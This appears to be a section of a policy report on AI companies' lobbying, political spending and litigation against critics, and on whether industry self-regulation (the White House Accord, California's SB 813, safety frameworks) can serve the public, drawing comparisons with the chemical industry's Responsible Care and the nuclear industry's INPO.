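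Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put total donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September. These donors want very different rules, so the total shows how much the industry cares about AI policy, but not how much it spent opposing regulation.

### Policy papers, allies and subpoenas

Policy papers cost little and can reach every legislator at once. The lobbying law doesn't count a document published for the general public as a lobbying contact. OpenAI's paper on "reverse federalism" gave Congress a ready-made plan for preemption, and an earlier one discussed tax reform and a four-day workweek. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concluded that companies can propose sweeping ideas that are unlikely to pass and later claim they warned Washington.

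That is too cynical about the frontier safety proposals, which closely resemble state laws and bills before Congress. Lehane also told Axios that OpenAI was promoting its ideas in the states because they had a better chance there. He said politicians "follow where the voters are". A paper that changes public opinion could therefore influence legislators even if none of them read it.

Disclosure rules for the allies that companies fund depend on where those allies operate. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) filed a form in California for a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose official name includes "sponsored by OpenAI". California requires such names so that voters can see who is paying. If a company gave the same money to a think tank in Washington, neither would usually have to disclose it to the public.

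In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over its conversion to a for-profit company. One was Encode, which was campaigning for SB 53, California's frontier safety law. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home while he was having dinner with his wife. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators.

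Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief that supported Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money, because Musk owns a rival AI company and might have wanted to support OpenAI's critics secretly. It doesn't explain the request for messages about SB 53 nearly as well, since that bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena. Lawyers can issue subpoenas without a judge's approval, so the public might never have heard about these subpoenas if the recipients had kept quiet. Instead, Encode received more attention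 than it ever had before.

### What the companies got for their money

The companies' biggest legislative campaigns failed. Minkin reports in *Big Tech's Lobbying is Relentless* that eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress considered the moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium and the second attempt at preemption both failed before the end of 2025, and Congress had not passed an antitrust exemption by early December 2026.

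The companies did better with the executive branch, as President Trump's orders on state AI laws and voluntary testing show. The Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence, reported that OpenAI backed the testing order of June 2026 and worked on it with the White House. But the administration also restricted two of Anthropic's models that month and later called the antitrust request "moat-digging".

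Comparing lobbying spending with results can be misleading because companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Anthropic spent more in the quarter when the government restricted its models than in the quarter before. Someone looking only at the totals might conclude that lobbying makes the government harsher.

Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and its success, partly because existing policy is hard to change. This difficulty helps explain why attempts to preempt state laws failed. It also means companies opposed to regulation can often get their way if Congress does nothing. POGO cited a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and most will fail when it ends in January. Many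 would have failed without any lobbying, because Congress passes few bills on any subject.

Donors' access to officials is easier to study than their influence on votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who were campaign donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. Donors evidently get better access, but the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any policy.

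Agenda-setting, or influence over which ideas officials consider, is harder to measure. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and fewer mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews can help researchers decide where to look, but experts' impressions can't establish how much any policy changed. If Congress spends a year debating how to preempt state laws and little time on whether to, OpenAI's papers may be part of the reason, but so may the White House, which also wanted preemption.

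Pressure is hardest to detect when it stops legislators from introducing a bill. If a state legislator drops a strict AI bill after seeing the advertisements against Bores, no vote or lobbying report records the decision. Calvin thinks Leading the Future came out of that race looking much less frightening, and state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But the total could rise even if legislators stopped introducing the strictest bills.

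Researchers could look for this by comparing state legislators who plan to run for Congress, and so have the most to fear from a federal super PAC, with colleagues who don't. If only those planning to run began sponsoring weaker AI bills after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, the threat probably worked.

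## Can industry-led rules serve the public?

Under industry-led regulation, companies write the rules that bind them, or fund a body that does, and they often enforce those rules too. Lehane acknowledged in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks of their most capable models. A company's engineers know its models better than any official does, and the company can tighten a rule within days of discovering a new danger. But a strict rule costs the company money, while much of the harm from a lax one would fall on other people.

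### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Its staff, and outsiders it invites | Its managers and board | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities |
| Industry code | Several companies, or a body they fund | The companies or that body | The other members, who may be able to expel a violator | The Frontier Model Forum's membership requirements |
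| Private assessors under public supervision | Usually the government | Private assessors that the government approves | The government | The audits in the draft Great American AI Act |
| Ordinary regulation | Legislators and officials | Government inspectors | Regulators and courts | Safety rules for nuclear power plants |

SB 53 mixes these arrangements by making a developer's own safety framework legally binding. This makes the framework much harder to ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, since vague promises are hard to break.

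### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). It most resembles an industry code, although the government helped to arrange it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should have:

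- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and the audits

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised that by December 31 it would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a board committee meeting on compliance.

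A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The companies set no date for finishing an audit, and none of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the findings. The companies committed only to aim to hold a board meeting, so a company could meet that commitment without ever holding one.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms in much the same way. The government has some leverage. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor could face an FTC case for deception, and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure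 to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Congress has not set a penalty for breaking the accord.

### California's SB 813

SB 813, which OpenAI endorsed on the day Governor Newsom signed it, puts private assessors under some public supervision. The bill changed a great deal before it passed. In the first version, private organizations chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have protected developers from almost any lawsuit over injuries or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

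By July 2026 the bill instead called for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have expertise in every field that uses AI. The final law contains neither the immunity nor the commission.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. These organizations must report every year on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding, but they don't have to report their findings. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer can cite an audit in its defense, though the audit won't decide the case.

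An assessor may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This condition rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a company can still switch to a more lenient assessor the following year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most, but it suggests that California's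 rule on fees is too weak by itself. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for AI evaluators, which would be closer to the Gujarat reform.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The companies that signed the White House Accord have to choose their auditors two years earlier. Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", so the companies will be largely free to decide who counts as an auditor and what an audit involves.

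### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Rules can be so costly to follow that they keep newcomers out, or so lenient that they let established companies do as they like.

In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to keep newcomers out with rules that only it could easily follow. Kahn (2026) recounts the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier companies and helped smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a revenue threshold. Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to state motor-vehicle offices and their long lines, and that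 models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

Both had a point. Suppose a mandatory test costs $5 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, so the test would cost it less than 0.01% of its annual revenue. The same test would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1%. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would protect the smallest ones, but not a growing rival just above the threshold. Congress could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

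Public regulators have protected established companies before. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states until 1978. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none.

Regulators can also be too lenient. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block dangerous models. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An AI agency that relied on the companies for staff and expertise could defer to them in the same way.

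Self-regulation by the companies doesn't avoid capture, because it gives them control of the rules without their having to influence a regulator. The FAA at least had legal duties and official records, which helped Congress find out what had gone wrong and tighten the law.

### How well AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

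A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop their own models. The more serious problem was that the White House had created no way to check what the companies did. The 2026 accord at least calls for outside auditors.

Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the other twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that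 these frameworks have no standardized external audits and, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no numerical limits on risk.

A company can also weaken a commitment instead of breaking it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment, and the companies' announcements and change logs often didn't mention this. Zhu's strict measure counts a change as silent if the announcement doesn't reveal its direction, as when a company goes from testing its models every three months to every six and says only that it has "updated its testing schedule". By that measure, 64% of material changes were silent. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies were more likely to be silent about weakening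 a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%).

These numbers are less certain than they look. AI models did the initial coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 cases, with no second human coder. If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which raises the 75% figure. Some commitments may also have been bad rules that were worth weakening.

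Zhu didn't test whether competition caused the changes, but OpenAI has itself linked its safeguards to competition. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Company policies can still affect behavior. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The pause followed an embarrassing public failure, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger nobody outside the company knew of.

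### The chemical industry and the nuclear industry

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress. The association could expel companies for breaking the codes, but it expelled none in the program's early years.

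Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from several thousand American plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier to begin with, and then improved more slowly than those that stayed out. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) used a different statistical method and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

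The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care made an accident about 69% less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and widely reported, whereas few people notice routine emissions. AI companies might likewise regulate themselves fairly well against failures that would embarrass them, such as a model hacking another business, but badly against risks that outsiders can't see.

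The nuclear industry's program began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO's inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, visited each plant about every two years and graded it. The chief executives learned one another's grades at a closed annual meeting.

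Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. Federal law also requires all the operators to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor they own. The industry's own insurer required INPO membership and charged poorly rated plants more.

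INPO still needed the government's help. Its inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO's criticism evidently had much more effect when the NRC might act on the same problem.

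The average reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, and no utility stayed out of INPO, so there is no comparison group.

Oversight by both INPO and the NRC could also fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid, damage that both organizations had missed. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant delay a safety inspection partly to spare the owner the cost.

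The public couldn't easily judge INPO's work either, because its plant reports were confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC keep its copies secret. Secrecy probably encouraged frank criticism among the utilities, but it also meant people living near a plant had to trust the industry's inspectors.

### Whether frontier AI has what INPO had

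| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible regulator | Yes, but not to enforce the codes | The NRC, which could close a plant | The government has stopped models, but without a settled procedure |
| Shared liability | Mostly reputation | Reputation and a shared accident bill | Mostly reputation |
| Expulsion that hurts | The association never used it | Loss of membership would endanger insurance | Companies can operate outside the Forum and the accord |
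| Regular inspection | Self-reporting | Visits about every two years | Mostly by invitation, with auditors promised |

Two industries are too few to show how much each condition matters. The chemical industry also had a strong regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but it enforced pollution law, not Responsible Care's codes. Peach Bottom suggests that an industry's own inspections work best when a regulator can also act on the faults they find. Shared liability gave nuclear utilities a reason, which chemical companies mostly lacked, to want strict inspections of one another.

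US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models in June, after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. That power is frightening, but it isn't yet a good substitute for the NRC. A utility could read the NRC's rules and know what would get its plant closed, whereas the administration has refused to publish its framework for testing AI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups on the left and right have asked for its release. Until the framework is public, an industry body can't warn its members that they are about to break the government's rules.

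AI companies share some of the reputational risk, since a disaster caused by one could bring restrictions on all. But no law makes Google help pay for harm caused by an OpenAI model. Congress could create a common fund like the nuclear industry's, giving each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would do little harm to a developer. SpaceXAI already competes without being a member, and two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the White House Accord. If membership became a condition of insurance or government contracts, expulsion would do much more harm. It would also need fair procedures and an antitrust review, because large members could use it to exclude a competitor.

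Inspection is improving, but companies still have much control over who inspects them. Semafor reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had investigated incidents at OpenAI. The timing of inspections also matters. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that companies will press for any pre-release test to be quick. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not it plans to release them. That is closer to INPO's regular visits.

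Competition makes peer inspection harder in AI than in nuclear power. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities were local monopolies, so they could show a neighboring company their best methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same subscribers, and a rival's inspector could learn valuable secrets. Independent assessors therefore suit AI better than inspectors from competing companies.

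Connor Leahy of ControlAI, an advocacy group, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". INPO is a partial counterexample, since the utilities' own inspectors probably made plants safer, but the NRC backed them. The draft Great American AI Act would have given AI assessors similar backing. The federal testing body, CAISI, would have licensed them, received their findings and referred violations to the Attorney General. Illinois's audit law will make developers publish summaries of their audit results. The signatories of the White House Accord could do some of this now by letting the task force choose their auditors and agreeing to publish the findings.
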